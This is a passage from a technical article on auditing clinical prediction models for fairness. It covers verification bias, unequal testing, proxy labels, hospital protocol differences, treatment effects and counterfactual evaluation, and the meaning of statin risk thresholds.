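| All flagged people tested, untested count as healthy | 19% / 18% | 84% / 91% | 5% / 5% | 80% / 80% |
| All flagged people tested, untested left out | 24% / 35% | 84% / 91% | 7% / 12% | 80% / 80% |

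With random testing, doctors find 160 of the sick people in group A and 100 in group B. Sensitivity stays at 80% because the cases they find are a fair sample of all cases. But when the model correctly flags a sick person who was never tested, the audit counts a false alarm, which happens 32 times in group A and 80 times in group B. Calibration also looks worse, because a model that correctly predicts an average risk of 20% in both groups seems to predict twice the true risk in group B.

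An auditor would probably conclude that the model over-diagnoses group B. If the hospital then raised the threshold for that group, the model would miss more sick people in the group that doctors already test less.

### Verification bias

Leaving out the untested patients would fix the problem if testing were random within each group, but doctors test people who look ill, and a model often responds to the same signs. Once a hospital starts using the model, staff may also order tests because of its flags. This distortion is called verification bias because doctors verify some of the model's answers more often than others.

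In the last two rows of the table, doctors test all 200 flagged people in each group. They use their remaining tests, 600 in group A and 300 in group B, on a random selection of the 800 people in each group the model did not flag. Of those 800, 40 (5%) have the disease, so the doctors find 30 of the model's misses in group A and 15 in group B. Measured sensitivity is 160/190 in group A and 160/175 in group B. The model looks better in group B because doctors check fewer of its negative results there.

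Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It uses the tested patients to estimate how common the disease is among people with a flag and among people without one, and applies those rates to everybody:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{P(\text{flag})\,P(Y=1 \mid \text{flag, tested})}{P(\text{flag})\,P(Y=1 \mid \text{flag, tested}) + P(\text{no flag})\,P(Y=1 \mid \text{no flag, tested})}$$

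In group B, 15 of the 300 unflagged people who had a test were ill. That is 5%, which implies 40 cases among all 800 unflagged people. Corrected sensitivity is 160/(160 + 40), or 80%, which matches the true value. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 15 cases. A 95% confidence interval for the 5% figure runs from about 3% to 8%, which puts sensitivity between about 71% and 87%. The correction would be impossible for a group in which doctors tested only flagged people.

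The correction assumes that testing depends only on recorded variables, so tested and untested people who are alike on those variables must have the same risk. The simple version uses only the flag, but an auditor can apply the formula separately by age, symptoms or anything else in the data.

The assumption fails when a doctor orders a test because a patient looks grey and breathless but doesn't record those signs. Suppose doctors in group B chose the 300 unflagged patients they tested so well that they found 30 of the 40 cases. Uncorrected sensitivity would be 84%. Applying the correction would give a false estimate of 80 cases among the 800 unflagged people and lower sensitivity to 67%, which is further from the truth. Good clinical judgement in one group could therefore make a fair model look biased against that group.

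### Training on incomplete labels

Unequal testing also affects what a model learns. Chang and colleagues simulated patients, so they knew who truly had the disease. They trained models on labels with missing diagnoses and scored the predictions against the patients' true disease status. They measured the gaps in within-group AUROC and in cross-group ranking.

Undertesting creates no accuracy gap between two groups when they have the same features and the same risk for any given features. The model cannot distinguish the groups, so any loss of accuracy affects both equally.

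When one group has more high-risk patients, the effect of undertesting depends on which group doctors undertest. Chang and colleagues proved that, under strict assumptions, undertesting the lower-risk group creates no gap. A sick person's chance of going undiagnosed then only falls as risk rises, so the labels still rank patients correctly. Undertesting the higher-risk group disrupts this ranking, because some very ill people are labeled healthy while less ill people from the other group are labeled sick.

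In the simulation, ten features determined each patient's risk score, and everyone with a score of 5 or more was ill. Doctors tested everyone above 5 in the lower-risk group. As the researchers raised the testing threshold for the higher-risk group from 5 to 7, the AUROC gap grew from 0.007 to 0.050 and the gap in cross-group ranking grew from 0.039 to 0.166. When they undertested the lower-risk group instead, the AUROC gap never exceeded about 0.01.

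The gaps between the groups hide a drop in AUROC for both, from 0.98 to 0.85 in the fully tested group and from 0.99 to 0.90 in the undertested group. An auditor who compared only these figures would think that the model favored the group whose diagnoses the doctors had missed.

The same features can also imply different risks in different groups, as heart attack symptoms do in men and women. A model that knows each patient's group can still avoid a performance gap if doctors weigh symptoms correctly for each group, even if they set the testing threshold too high. If they judge women by men's symptoms, a gap can appear. In a simulation with the same testing threshold for both groups, the AUROC gap rose from 0.002 to 0.134 as the disease in one group came to depend differently on four of the ten features.

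These results assume perfect tests, fixed testing thresholds and features that completely separate sick patients from healthy ones. They are useful for deciding which patterns of testing to worry about, but they don't predict how large the gap would be in a real hospital.

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose a correction. Their method first fits one model of the disease to tested patients only and another that estimates each patient's chance of getting a test. It then gives every untested patient a provisional label, which is the predicted risk from the disease model, and refits that model to all patients. It repeats these two steps until the predictions settle. For each patient, the refitting minimizes

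$$\mathcal{L}(q, \hat{y}) + q\,\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, \hat{y}\,\hat{t}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction (cross-entropy), $q$ is the test result or provisional label, $\hat{y}$ the predicted risk and $\hat{t}$ the chance of a test. The first term pulls the prediction towards $q$. The second compares the recorded label with the chance that the patient is both ill and tested. It lowers the predicted risk of an untested patient most when doctors usually test such patients, and has no effect when they never do.

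In one simulation, doctors tested a quarter of patients, and the group with half as much disease was twice as likely to be tested. The simplest remedy, training a model on tested patients alone, had the highest median AUROC at 0.82, compared with 0.79 for the new method and 0.66 for a model that treated untested patients as healthy. But it was less reliable across different simulated diseases, where its AUROC fell as low as 0.62, while the new method's never fell below 0.77.

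Chang and Wiens also used records of 5,301 intensive care patients, about 90% of whom had a blood culture, a common test for infection. They treated the recorded sepsis diagnoses as true and hid some of them according to invented testing rules. The new method reached a median AUROC of 0.62, close to the 0.63 of a model trained on the full labels, but three of the eight alternatives had smaller gaps between Black and White patients. One of those three ranked patients worse than chance, so a method could have a small gap and still perform poorly.

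The method shares the main weakness of Begg and Greenes's correction, since it assumes that testing depends only on recorded variables. It also assumes that, given those variables, group membership affects testing but not the disease. A disease that presents differently in women and men would violate this second assumption.

### How unequal testing is in practice

A difference between 80% and 50% is much larger than most differences researchers have found in hospital records, at least after adjustment. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) covers 336,824 emergency visits in Boston and 541,310 in Michigan. In Boston, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count, a gap of 9.1 percentage points. The White patients were nine years older on average, and nurses had judged their cases more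 urgent. When the researchers matched each Black patient's visit to a White patient's visit with the same age, sex, main complaint and urgency score, the gap shrank to 1.7 points in Boston and 2.0 points in Michigan.

White patients in the matched Boston sample were also slightly more likely to have a blood culture (10.3% versus 9.5%), but Black patients were more likely to have a troponin test for heart damage (19.3% versus 17.2%). If infections were equally common and testing were random, the difference in blood cultures would make recorded infections about 8% rarer in Black patients. Under the same assumptions, the difference in troponin tests would make recorded heart damage rarer in White patients.

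Matching kept only about half of the Black patients' visits in Boston and a fifth of the White patients' visits, probably those with common complaints. Matching on the urgency score could also hide bias if nurses underrate the urgency of Black patients' symptoms, although the results were similar without the score. The study cannot show who needed a test, so a higher testing rate might mean better care or unnecessary testing.

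Two studies of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, used records from the same Boston hospital for 2008 to 2019 to examine how often intensive care staff repeat a measurement. Teotia and colleagues studied blood glucose in 24,927 patients, and *Potential source of bias in AI models* (2025) studied lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, in 15,601. Both adjusted for age, other illnesses, severity and other recorded factors. Both used regression models, but the lactate study estimated the chance of a first-day test with targeted maximum likelihood estimation, which combines a model of the outcome with a model of who belongs to each group.

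The table gives odds ratios for having any test on the first day and rate ratios for the number of tests per day over the whole stay, with 95% confidence intervals. A rate ratio of 0.94 means 6% fewer tests.

| Comparison | Glucose, first day | Glucose, tests per day | Lactate, first day | Lactate, tests per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black vs White | 1.00 (0.87–1.16) | 1.06 (1.01–1.12) | 1.19 (1.06–1.34) | 1.01 (0.94–1.09) |
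| Hispanic vs White | 1.05 (0.82–1.35) | 1.11 (1.01–1.21) | 0.98 (0.89–1.08) | 1.12 (0.99–1.26) |
| Asian vs White | 0.80 (0.62–1.03) | 1.04 (0.94–1.15) | 1.08 (0.93–1.24) | 1.08 (0.95–1.23) |
| Women vs men | 1.06 | 0.94 | 1.02 (0.96–1.09) | 0.94 (0.90–0.98) |
| Proficient in English vs not | 0.98 (0.82–1.17) | 1.08 (1.01–1.15) | 1.04 (0.93–1.16) | 1.06 (0.97–1.16) |

The glucose study compares men with women, so the table inverts its ratios for sex. The table omits the study's intervals for men because they duplicate those of other groups and look like copying errors.

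Most of the differences are small or absent, and none of the statistically significant ones shows less testing of a racial minority. Women had about 6% fewer tests per day in both studies. The largest effect in the lactate study was from admission type, not demographics. Patients with a planned admission had 70% more tests per day than others, although the article's discussion reports the opposite of its results. Laboratories often measure lactate as part of a panel of blood tests, so routine monitoring after planned surgery might explain the higher rate.

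The lactate study's first-day result is hard to interpret. The article attributes the comparison of who was tested to the final 15,601 patients, but that group excludes everyone without a lactate reading, and the article lists no missing first-day values for it. The comparison presumably used the 19,635 patients left before that exclusion.

Both studies also miss an important kind of undertesting because they include only patients who met the criteria for sepsis. Those criteria depend partly on blood cultures, so a patient whose infection nobody investigated would not appear in either study.

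### Cost as a label for need

Even with complete records, a label can measure the wrong thing. One American risk score, for example, used health-care costs as a stand-in for need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined this score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the score for a programme that offered extra care. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

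Black patients at the hospital had higher average annual costs than White patients, \$8,442 compared with \$7,540, according to the article's table of patient characteristics, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. But their costs were only 12% higher, while they averaged 58% more chronic illnesses (1.9 compared with 1.2). They also had more emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits, which suggests that they got less routine care.

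Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity in illness between Black and White patients with the same score would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem with cost as a label through an ordinary calibration check. They compared patients with the same score, using illness as the outcome. Auditors can do the same whenever the records contain a second measure of what the model is supposed to predict. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost, because it is easy to measure and reliably reflects how much care people use. This is true of a check against cost itself, but not of the check against illness.

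### Unequal quality of the inputs

A model's inputs can be less reliable in one group even when the labels are sound. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* followed 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history of colorectal cancer (5.9% versus 8.4%) and more likely not to know their family history (7.2% versus 4.4%), although slightly more of them developed the cancer within ten years (1.5% versus 1.3%).

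A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants (odds ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.29). A model without race as an input has to use one value for everyone, and its estimate of a 26% increase was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, who conducted the study, attribute much of this to incomplete reporting by Black participants. But missing reports alone could hardly have such a large effect. Suppose that 8% of people have a family history, that it raises their risk by 74%, and that half of them don't report it. The people who report none then include some at higher risk, but so few that the measured increase falls only to about 69%. For the association to disappear, many people who report a family history would have to be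 wrong, or family history would have to matter less in Black participants for some other reason.

Adding race improved calibration but barely improved ranking, with AUROC among Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611. Race helped the model account for more than poor data on relatives, because Black participants without a known family history had 38% higher odds of cancer than similar White participants. The researchers attribute this partly to differences in screening, access to care and environment.

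### What better labels can repair

Poor labels, which made a fair model look biased in the random-testing example, can also hide bias. Suppose that the 100 undiagnosed people in group B all have unusual symptoms, and that a model trained on the hospital's records has learned to ignore those symptoms. It flags 80 of the 100 diagnosed people in group B and none of the undiagnosed people. Its measured sensitivity is 80%, the same as in group A, but its true sensitivity in group B is 40%. The model and the audit both miss the undiagnosed people because both rely on the doctors' decisions.

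Re-annotation, in which experts review the original images or notes, can correct mistakes in reading or coding, including those made by software that extracts labels from radiology reports. It works best when the reviewers do not know the patient's group or the model's output. It can't supply the result of a blood test that nobody ordered, and reviewers may share the habits of the doctors whose work they check.

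Hard outcomes such as death depend less on judgement. The colorectal cancer study, for example, combined surveys with state cancer registries and death records, so it could count cases that participants had not reported. But a registry includes only diagnosed cancers, and deaths also depend on the quality of care, since treatment can prevent an outcome that a model correctly predicted.

Universal testing is the most direct way to deal with undertesting. If everyone in both groups gets the same test, doctors' decisions no longer affect who gets a label, although the test may still be less accurate in one group. When universal testing is too expensive, a hospital can test a random sample of the people whom the model did not flag. Random sampling makes the assumption behind Begg and Greenes's correction true by design, but the sample has to be large enough in each group to find more than a few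 missed cases.

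## Hospital protocols and treatment effects

The same model can make more mistakes in one hospital than in another, even with perfect labels, because hospitals treat their patients differently. Each hospital turns guidelines, which are published recommendations, into its own protocols. A protocol sets, for instance, when a nurse should start a drug and how often to check its effect. Protocols therefore affect what data the model receives and which events happen at all. If one group of patients mostly goes to a hospital where the model makes more mistakes, an audit will find a gap between the groups.

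### One guideline, many protocols

French and international guidelines recommend treating critically ill patients with insulin once their blood glucose reaches 1.5 g/L, and keeping it at or below 1.8 g/L. *Insulin therapy and blood glucose management in critically ill patients* (Desgrouas, Demiselle and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 69 French intensive care units on one day in November 2021. All but two had a written protocol. The 64 units that supplied details used 35 different target ranges, with upper limits from 0.8 to 2.7 g/L. The most common upper limit was the recommended 1.8 g/L, but only 27 units used it. Some units never measured glucose more often than every four hours, although the guidelines recommend every two.

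Practice also differs from protocol. Among patients receiving intravenous insulin under a protocol, 46% of glucose readings were above the unit's own target.

In *Variability in Intravenous Insulin Infusion Management in Italian Intensive Care Units*, Pujia, Neri and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread in answers from 128 Italian nurses, 93% of whom reported a standard protocol. An American guideline advises acting when glucose stays at or above 180 mg/dL (1.8 g/L) and checking it at least hourly until it is stable. Half the nurses reported starting insulin at 180 mg/dL, while 32% waited until 200 and 18% started at 140 or 160. Only about a third reported hourly checks. Answers also varied with the type of hospital.

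| Reported practice | Hospital trusts | University hospitals | Local healthcare organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start insulin at 200 mg/dL | 50% | 27% | 25% |
| Check hourly until stable | 40% | 39% | 23% |
| Check every four hours until stable | 14% | 17% | 58% |

The French survey is the stronger evidence because units sent in their protocols, although only 69 of the 219 invited took part. The Italian nurses described their usual practice from memory, and several may have worked in the same unit.

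Neither survey tested a prediction model, but such differences could affect one. A model that predicts dangerously low glucose from recent readings would have four times as many readings in a unit that checks every hour as in one that checks every four hours.

### A gap that exists in neither hospital

Suppose a model finds 90% of cases at one hospital and 60% at another, and these rates are the same for groups A and B. Each group has 100 cases, but 80 of group A's are at the first hospital and 80 of group B's are at the second.

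| | Sensitivity | Group A: cases | Group A: found | Group B: cases | Group B: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 90% | 80 | 72 | 20 | 18 |
| Hospital 2 | 60% | 20 | 12 | 80 | 48 |
| Both | | 100 | 84 | 100 | 66 |

The crude gap is 18 percentage points (84% against 66%), and the gap within each hospital is zero.

A sepsis model made by Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, could produce a gap in a similar way. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model's second version in four health systems, each of which had tuned it on local data. The model scores patients from 0 to 100. The threshold for detecting 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta.

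Emory and MetroHealth had 90% of the sepsis cases in Black patients but 37% of those in White patients. If all four health systems had used a threshold of 30, sensitivity would have been above 60% at Emory and MetroHealth, close to 60% in Oregon and below 60% in Michigan. An audit that pooled the four would then have found higher sensitivity in Black patients, even if the model worked equally well for both groups within each health system.

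Local routines also affected which patients the model could help. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour until a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan, but only 10% at Emory. Their fairness audit analyzed the four systems separately, and each group's sepsis rate seemed to explain its AUROC. However, AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so this result doesn't rule out gaps in sensitivity.

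### Adjusting for the hospital

The simplest adjustment is stratification, which means auditing each hospital separately. An auditor who wants a single figure for each group can then average its results across hospitals, using the same hospital weights for both groups. With equal weights, sensitivity in the example is 75% in both groups, which is what the audit would have found if each group's cases had been split evenly between the two hospitals. Stratification can leave too few cases for a precise estimate. Group B has only 20 cases at hospital 1, so the 95% confidence interval for its 90% sensitivity runs from about 70% to 97%.

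A regression with site fixed effects gives every hospital its own baseline and estimates one gap for all of them. Among patients who have the condition,

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1) = \alpha_h + \beta g,$$

where $\alpha_h$ is the sensitivity for group A at hospital $h$, $g$ is 1 for patients in group B and 0 for those in group A, and $\beta$ is the average gap within hospitals. In a linear regression, each hospital's weight in that average is $n_A n_B/(n_A+n_B)$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are its numbers of cases in the two groups. A hospital with 50 cases in each group has a weight of 25, one with 98 and 2 has a weight of about 2, and one that treats only a single group has no weight. In a highly segregated health system, $\beta$ may therefore describe a small minority of hospitals. It can also conceal opposite gaps, since a 10-point gap in favour of group A at one hospital and a 10-point gap in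 favour of group B at another may average to zero.

A multilevel model treats the hospital baselines as draws from a common distribution, usually $\alpha_h \sim N(\mu, \tau^2)$. It estimates how much hospitals differ ($\tau$) and pulls small hospitals' estimates towards the average, which makes those estimates less erratic. Desgrouas and colleagues used such a model to study glucose levels. An auditor can also let the gap vary between hospitals.

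The basic multilevel model assumes that a hospital's baseline is unrelated to which patients it treats, and the two-hospital example violates that assumption. If a health system had many hospitals like these two, with 100 cases in each, a linear version of the model would estimate a gap of about 2 points. With five cases in each, the estimate would be about 15 points, close to the crude gap, because five cases are too few to estimate a hospital's baseline reliably. The usual remedy is to add each hospital's share of group B patients as another variable. The estimated gap within hospitals is then zero again, and a separate coefficient shows that sensitivity falls by 5 points for every 10-point rise in that share.

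Averaging across hospitals can also hide how much a model's performance varies. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for Epic's original sepsis model, with a heterogeneity index (the share of variation between results that chance does not explain) of 99.7%. The index tends to be high in samples this large (922,754 in total) even when the differences are modest, so a hospital considering the model would learn more from the range of results.

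### When treatment prevents the predicted event

Hospitals act on predictions, and successful treatment changes the outcomes that auditors use to score the model. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. In each group, the model flags 80 of those 100 patients and 90 of the other 900. Treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 80 in group A and in none of the 80 in group B.

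| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 80 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Recorded sensitivity | 67% | 80% |
| Recorded false positive rate | 14% | 10% |
| Recorded positive predictive value | 24% | 47% |

The 40 patients in group A whom treatment saved count as false alarms, so better care makes the model look worse on all three measures.

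Treatment can also hide a gap in sensitivity between groups. If the model had flagged only 67 of the 100 patients in group B, recorded sensitivity would be 67% in both groups, even though the model would have found 80% of the at-risk patients in group A and 67% in group B. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022) warn in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* that a discriminatory model can appear fair in ordinary audits when one group gets more treatment or responds better to it.

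Closing the recorded gap in sensitivity can create a real one. To raise group A's recorded sensitivity from 67% to 80%, the hospital would have to lower the threshold until the model flagged 89 of the group's 100 at-risk patients, compared with 80 in group B. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) proved in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* that equal recorded rates imply equal rates in the absence of treatment only under strict conditions, which they consider unlikely in practice.

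### Counterfactual outcomes

Coston and colleagues propose scoring the model against what would have happened without treatment, written $Y^0$. Counterfactual sensitivity is

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y^0=1, A=a),$$

which is 80% in both groups. Nobody observes $Y^0$ for a treated patient, so an auditor has to estimate it from similar patients who went untreated. One method gives each untreated patient a weight of $1/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the chance that such a patient would get treatment.

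Suppose that staff in group A treated a random half of the flagged patients, and that the treatment always worked. The 40 flagged patients who deteriorated were all untreated, so each has a weight of 2 and together they count as 80. Staff treated none of the unflagged patients, so the 20 who deteriorated each have a weight of 1. The estimate is 80/(80 + 20), or 80%, which is the correct value.

This calculation needs three assumptions. One is consistency, which means that a patient's recorded outcome is the outcome under the treatment they received, and that treating one patient does not affect another. It could fail in a busy unit, where an alert for one patient takes a nurse away from another.

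Exchangeability means that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome. Suppose staff still treated half of the flagged patients but chose them using signs they did not record, and so treated 60 of the 80 who would have deteriorated. Only 20 flagged patients would then deteriorate, weighting would count them as 40, and the estimate would fall to 40/60, or 67%. As with verification bias, good clinical judgement can bias the corrected estimate.

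Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. If staff had treated every flagged patient and the treatment had worked half the time, the recorded counts would be the same as before, but there would be no untreated flagged patients to weight. A protocol that requires treatment after every alert therefore makes this correction impossible. In intensive care, where nobody goes without treatment, the baseline would have to be usual care without the alert.

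Coston and colleagues prefer a doubly robust estimator, which combines a model of who gets treatment with a model of the untreated outcome and works if either model is right. They tested it on more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, using a model that predicted the risk if a case were not investigated. The model looked poorly calibrated by race when compared with recorded outcomes, because Black families' cases were more likely to be investigated and investigation reduced the risk. It was well calibrated when assessed with the doubly robust estimator. Wastvedt and colleagues extend the counterfactual approach to combined groups, such as Black women, using weights like those in the example.

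Equal counterfactual sensitivity still does not mean equal benefit. In the example, the model flags 80 patients at risk in each group, but the alerts prevent 40 events in group A and none in group B. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, show that the number of events prevented is

$$(1-\rho) \times \text{true positives},$$

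where $\rho$ is the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it. Sensitivity measured before launch is a reliable guide to benefit only if $\rho$ is the same for everyone. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.5 in group A and 1 in group B. The recorded sensitivities suggest that the model serves group A worse, when group A is the only group it helps.

### Clinicians' actions as predictors

Treatment decisions also enter a model's inputs. A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders a troponin test, and a model can learn that patients with this order are at higher risk, whatever the result. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested how well such clues predict risk, using 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. Their models used basic facts known at admission and billing records from the first day, which listed tests and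 drugs but no test results or vital signs.

| Outcome | AUROC from billing and admission data | Published AUROC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues consider these results close. But when predicting deaths, the billing model ranks a pair of patients wrongly 11% of the time, compared with 5% for the full-record model, so test results and notes may add a good deal. The comparison is also indirect, because the full-record models came from two other hospitals. Still, much of the information clearly comes from clinicians' actions.

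A model that relies on those actions may fail when doctors have not yet noticed a problem. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of an early Epic sepsis model, whose AUROC was 0.62 for all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the evaluators excluded predictions made after staff had begun to plan treatment. The exclusion also changed the mix of patients, so the loss of clues from staff actions may not explain the whole drop. The newer version's AUROC dropped much less. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 overall and 0.80 to 0.90 before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

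This dependence can produce a gap between groups. If doctors recognise sepsis later in one group, their orders come later, and the model's alerts may too. The dependence can also prevent a model from working at another hospital, because a lactate order means little where the protocol requires the test for every new patient.

### Self-fulfilling predictions

A model's good performance after deployment can be a sign of harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, then treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours because they have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy,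 so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit.

Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast tumours. Six-month survival is 70% for slow tumours, with or without treatment, and for fast tumours it is 40% with treatment and 20% without. If patients with fast tumours stop being treated after the model's launch, 20 more of them die within six months, yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because outcomes now differ more between the two kinds of patient. If fast tumours were more common in one group, that group would bear most of the harm.

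A rise in AUROC is not always bad. The proofs assume that the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody and that the model uses one yes-or-no feature. If a hospital that treated nobody starts treating high-risk patients, a fall in AUROC means the treatment is working, and a rise means it is doing harm.

Calibration is more informative in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast tumours but only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model that is well calibrated before and after launch has not changed anyone's outcomes, so it has been useless for choosing treatment. Auditors who monitor calibration in each group should therefore ask why it changed before they retrain the model, because retraining it to predict 20% survival would hide the harm by treating the lower survival as normal.

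### Fairness at another site

A model that is fair in one hospital may be unfair in another. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise skin conditions in photographs from an American teledermatology service. They measured how often the right condition was among the model's top three answers. The largest gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on American test cases and 12.86 points on cases from Colombia. The two test sets were about the same size, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

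A second experiment found a similar problem within one Boston hospital. The researchers trained a model in general intensive care units to predict stays longer than three days, then tested it in cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but the model did relatively badly for people aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively well for them in the cardiac units. Adjusting its predictions to equalise error rates by age cut the gap to 0.8 points in the general units but widened it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units.

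According to Schrouff and colleagues, equalized odds should carry over from one hospital to another if the model's inputs have the same distribution in both among patients of the same group and the same true state. For example, if sick women aged 70 have the same mix of symptoms, test results and treatments in both hospitals, the model will flag the same share of them. This condition is hard to meet because hospitals often differ in their patients' severity of illness, their testing and their protocols. In Boston, patients in the two kinds of unit differed in age, sex and other illnesses, and their treatment differed even after adjustment for those differences.

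In *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (November 2026), Kumar and Rose tested a popular remedy for groups with little data, which is to give their records more weight, copy them or generate artificial ones. They trained models to predict death in hospital, using 43,663 heart failure admissions in Boston and 23,566 at Stanford, and tested all the models on later Stanford admissions.

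No method reliably improved AUROC within groups, and gains in sensitivity depended on the threshold. For example, one method for generating artificial patients raised sensitivity by 4 to 13 points in some groups at a threshold of 50%, but it did not improve the models' poor sensitivity at the threshold that maximised accuracy in training.

Results also depended on the training site. Among models with good AUROCs, those from Stanford had moderate positive predictive value and very low sensitivity on later Stanford patients, while those from Boston had low positive predictive value and moderate sensitivity. This may be because deaths were more common in the Boston data (8% of White patients, compared with 5% at Stanford), so models trained there may have predicted higher risks.

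Without the extra data, every Stanford model identified fewer than 5% of deaths in every group. Sensitivity therefore differed by less than five percentage points between groups, so the models could have passed an equal opportunity audit despite missing nearly everyone who died.

### Whether adjusting for the hospital excuses the gap

Adjusting for the hospital can look like an excuse for unequal error rates. In the two-hospital example, the model misses 34 of every 100 cases in group B and 16 in group A. Within each hospital, it is equally likely to miss a case from either group, but that does not help the patients it misses. Group B's concentration in hospital 2 may result from segregated housing, insurance rules or past discrimination. If so, the hospital is a mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of the harm from the estimated disparity.

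The crude gap of 18 points shows how the whole system serves each group, which matters to a health authority. The adjusted gap of zero shows that patients from both groups fare equally when they use the same hospital, which helps a hospital decide whether to investigate how the model handles group B. An audit that publishes both gaps shows that the problem lies in the difference between the hospitals.

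I think the reply is right, but a gap of zero within hospitals does not rule out a mistake by the model's developers. Sensitivity at hospital 2 may be low because its staff rarely measure vital signs, or because the developers trained the model only on patients from hospital 1. Site adjustment removes the gap in both cases, so it cannot distinguish between them. Running the model on hospital 1's records after deleting most of the vital signs would help distinguish them. If sensitivity there fell from 90% to about 60%, sparse measurement would be enough to explain the difference.

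## When clinical guidelines create the difference

A guideline can make a model's error rates differ between groups even if every hospital follows it exactly. It may set one treatment threshold for groups with different risks, or define a disease differently by sex, age or race. It may also limit screening to certain people, so that only they enter the data.

### How a treatment threshold gets its meaning

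Statins lower cholesterol and help prevent heart attacks and strokes. For people without heart disease, American guidelines base the decision to offer a statin largely on their predicted ten-year risk of either event. Until March 2026, doctors calculated that risk with the Pooled Cohort Equations, which had separate formulas for Black women, White women, Black men and White men. The main threshold for a statin was a risk of 7.5%, and the 2018 guideline added a threshold of 20% for high-intensity treatment.

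Foryciarz (2021), in *The Meaning of Thresholds*, explains how the guideline committee chose the 7.5% threshold in 2013. Using trial results, the committee compared how many people must take a statin to prevent one heart attack or stroke with how many must take one to cause one extra case of diabetes. At a risk of 7.5%, statins prevented more heart attacks and strokes than they caused cases of diabetes. If the committee had counted these harms as equal, the break-even point would have been about 2.5% for moderate-intensity statins and 6% for high-intensity ones. The committee considered a heart attack worse than diabetes, which would push the break-even point lower still, so 7.5% was a cautious expert judgement rather than a calculated value.

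The committee also assumed that statins cut risk by a similar proportion in every group. If that proportion is 30%, doctors have to treat 44 people at 7.5% risk to prevent one event, whatever the patients' sex or race. A single threshold then treats people alike as long as a predicted risk of 7.5% means a real risk of 7.5% in every group, even if error rates differ. Men usually have higher risks than women of the same age, so a calibrated model tends to have higher sensitivity and a higher false positive rate in men, as in group B of the three-level example.

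### Forcing the error rates to match

Foryciarz's explanation supplements a study of what happens when developers equalise the error rates anyway. The researchers pooled six American cohorts, with 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 who had no cardiovascular disease and took no statins at the start. They trained logistic regression models on 80% of these people and tested them on 10%. One version had no fairness constraint. Another recalibrated that version's predictions separately for Black women, Black men, other women and other men, using the remaining 10%. The equalized odds version added a training penalty for differences between the four groups in false positive and false negative rates at risk thresholds of 7.5% and 20%.

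The researchers then compared each threshold with the real risk of people whose score was exactly at it:

$$\text{threshold calibration error} = t - g_a(t),$$

where $t$ is the threshold and $g_a(t)$ is the observed risk in group $a$ among people with a predicted risk of $t$. The table converts the overall errors into observed risks. Its last column gives the standard deviation of the four groups' calibration errors.

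| Version | Observed risk at a score of 7.5% | Observed risk at a score of 20% | Spread between groups at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 6.3% | 19.4% | 1.6 points |
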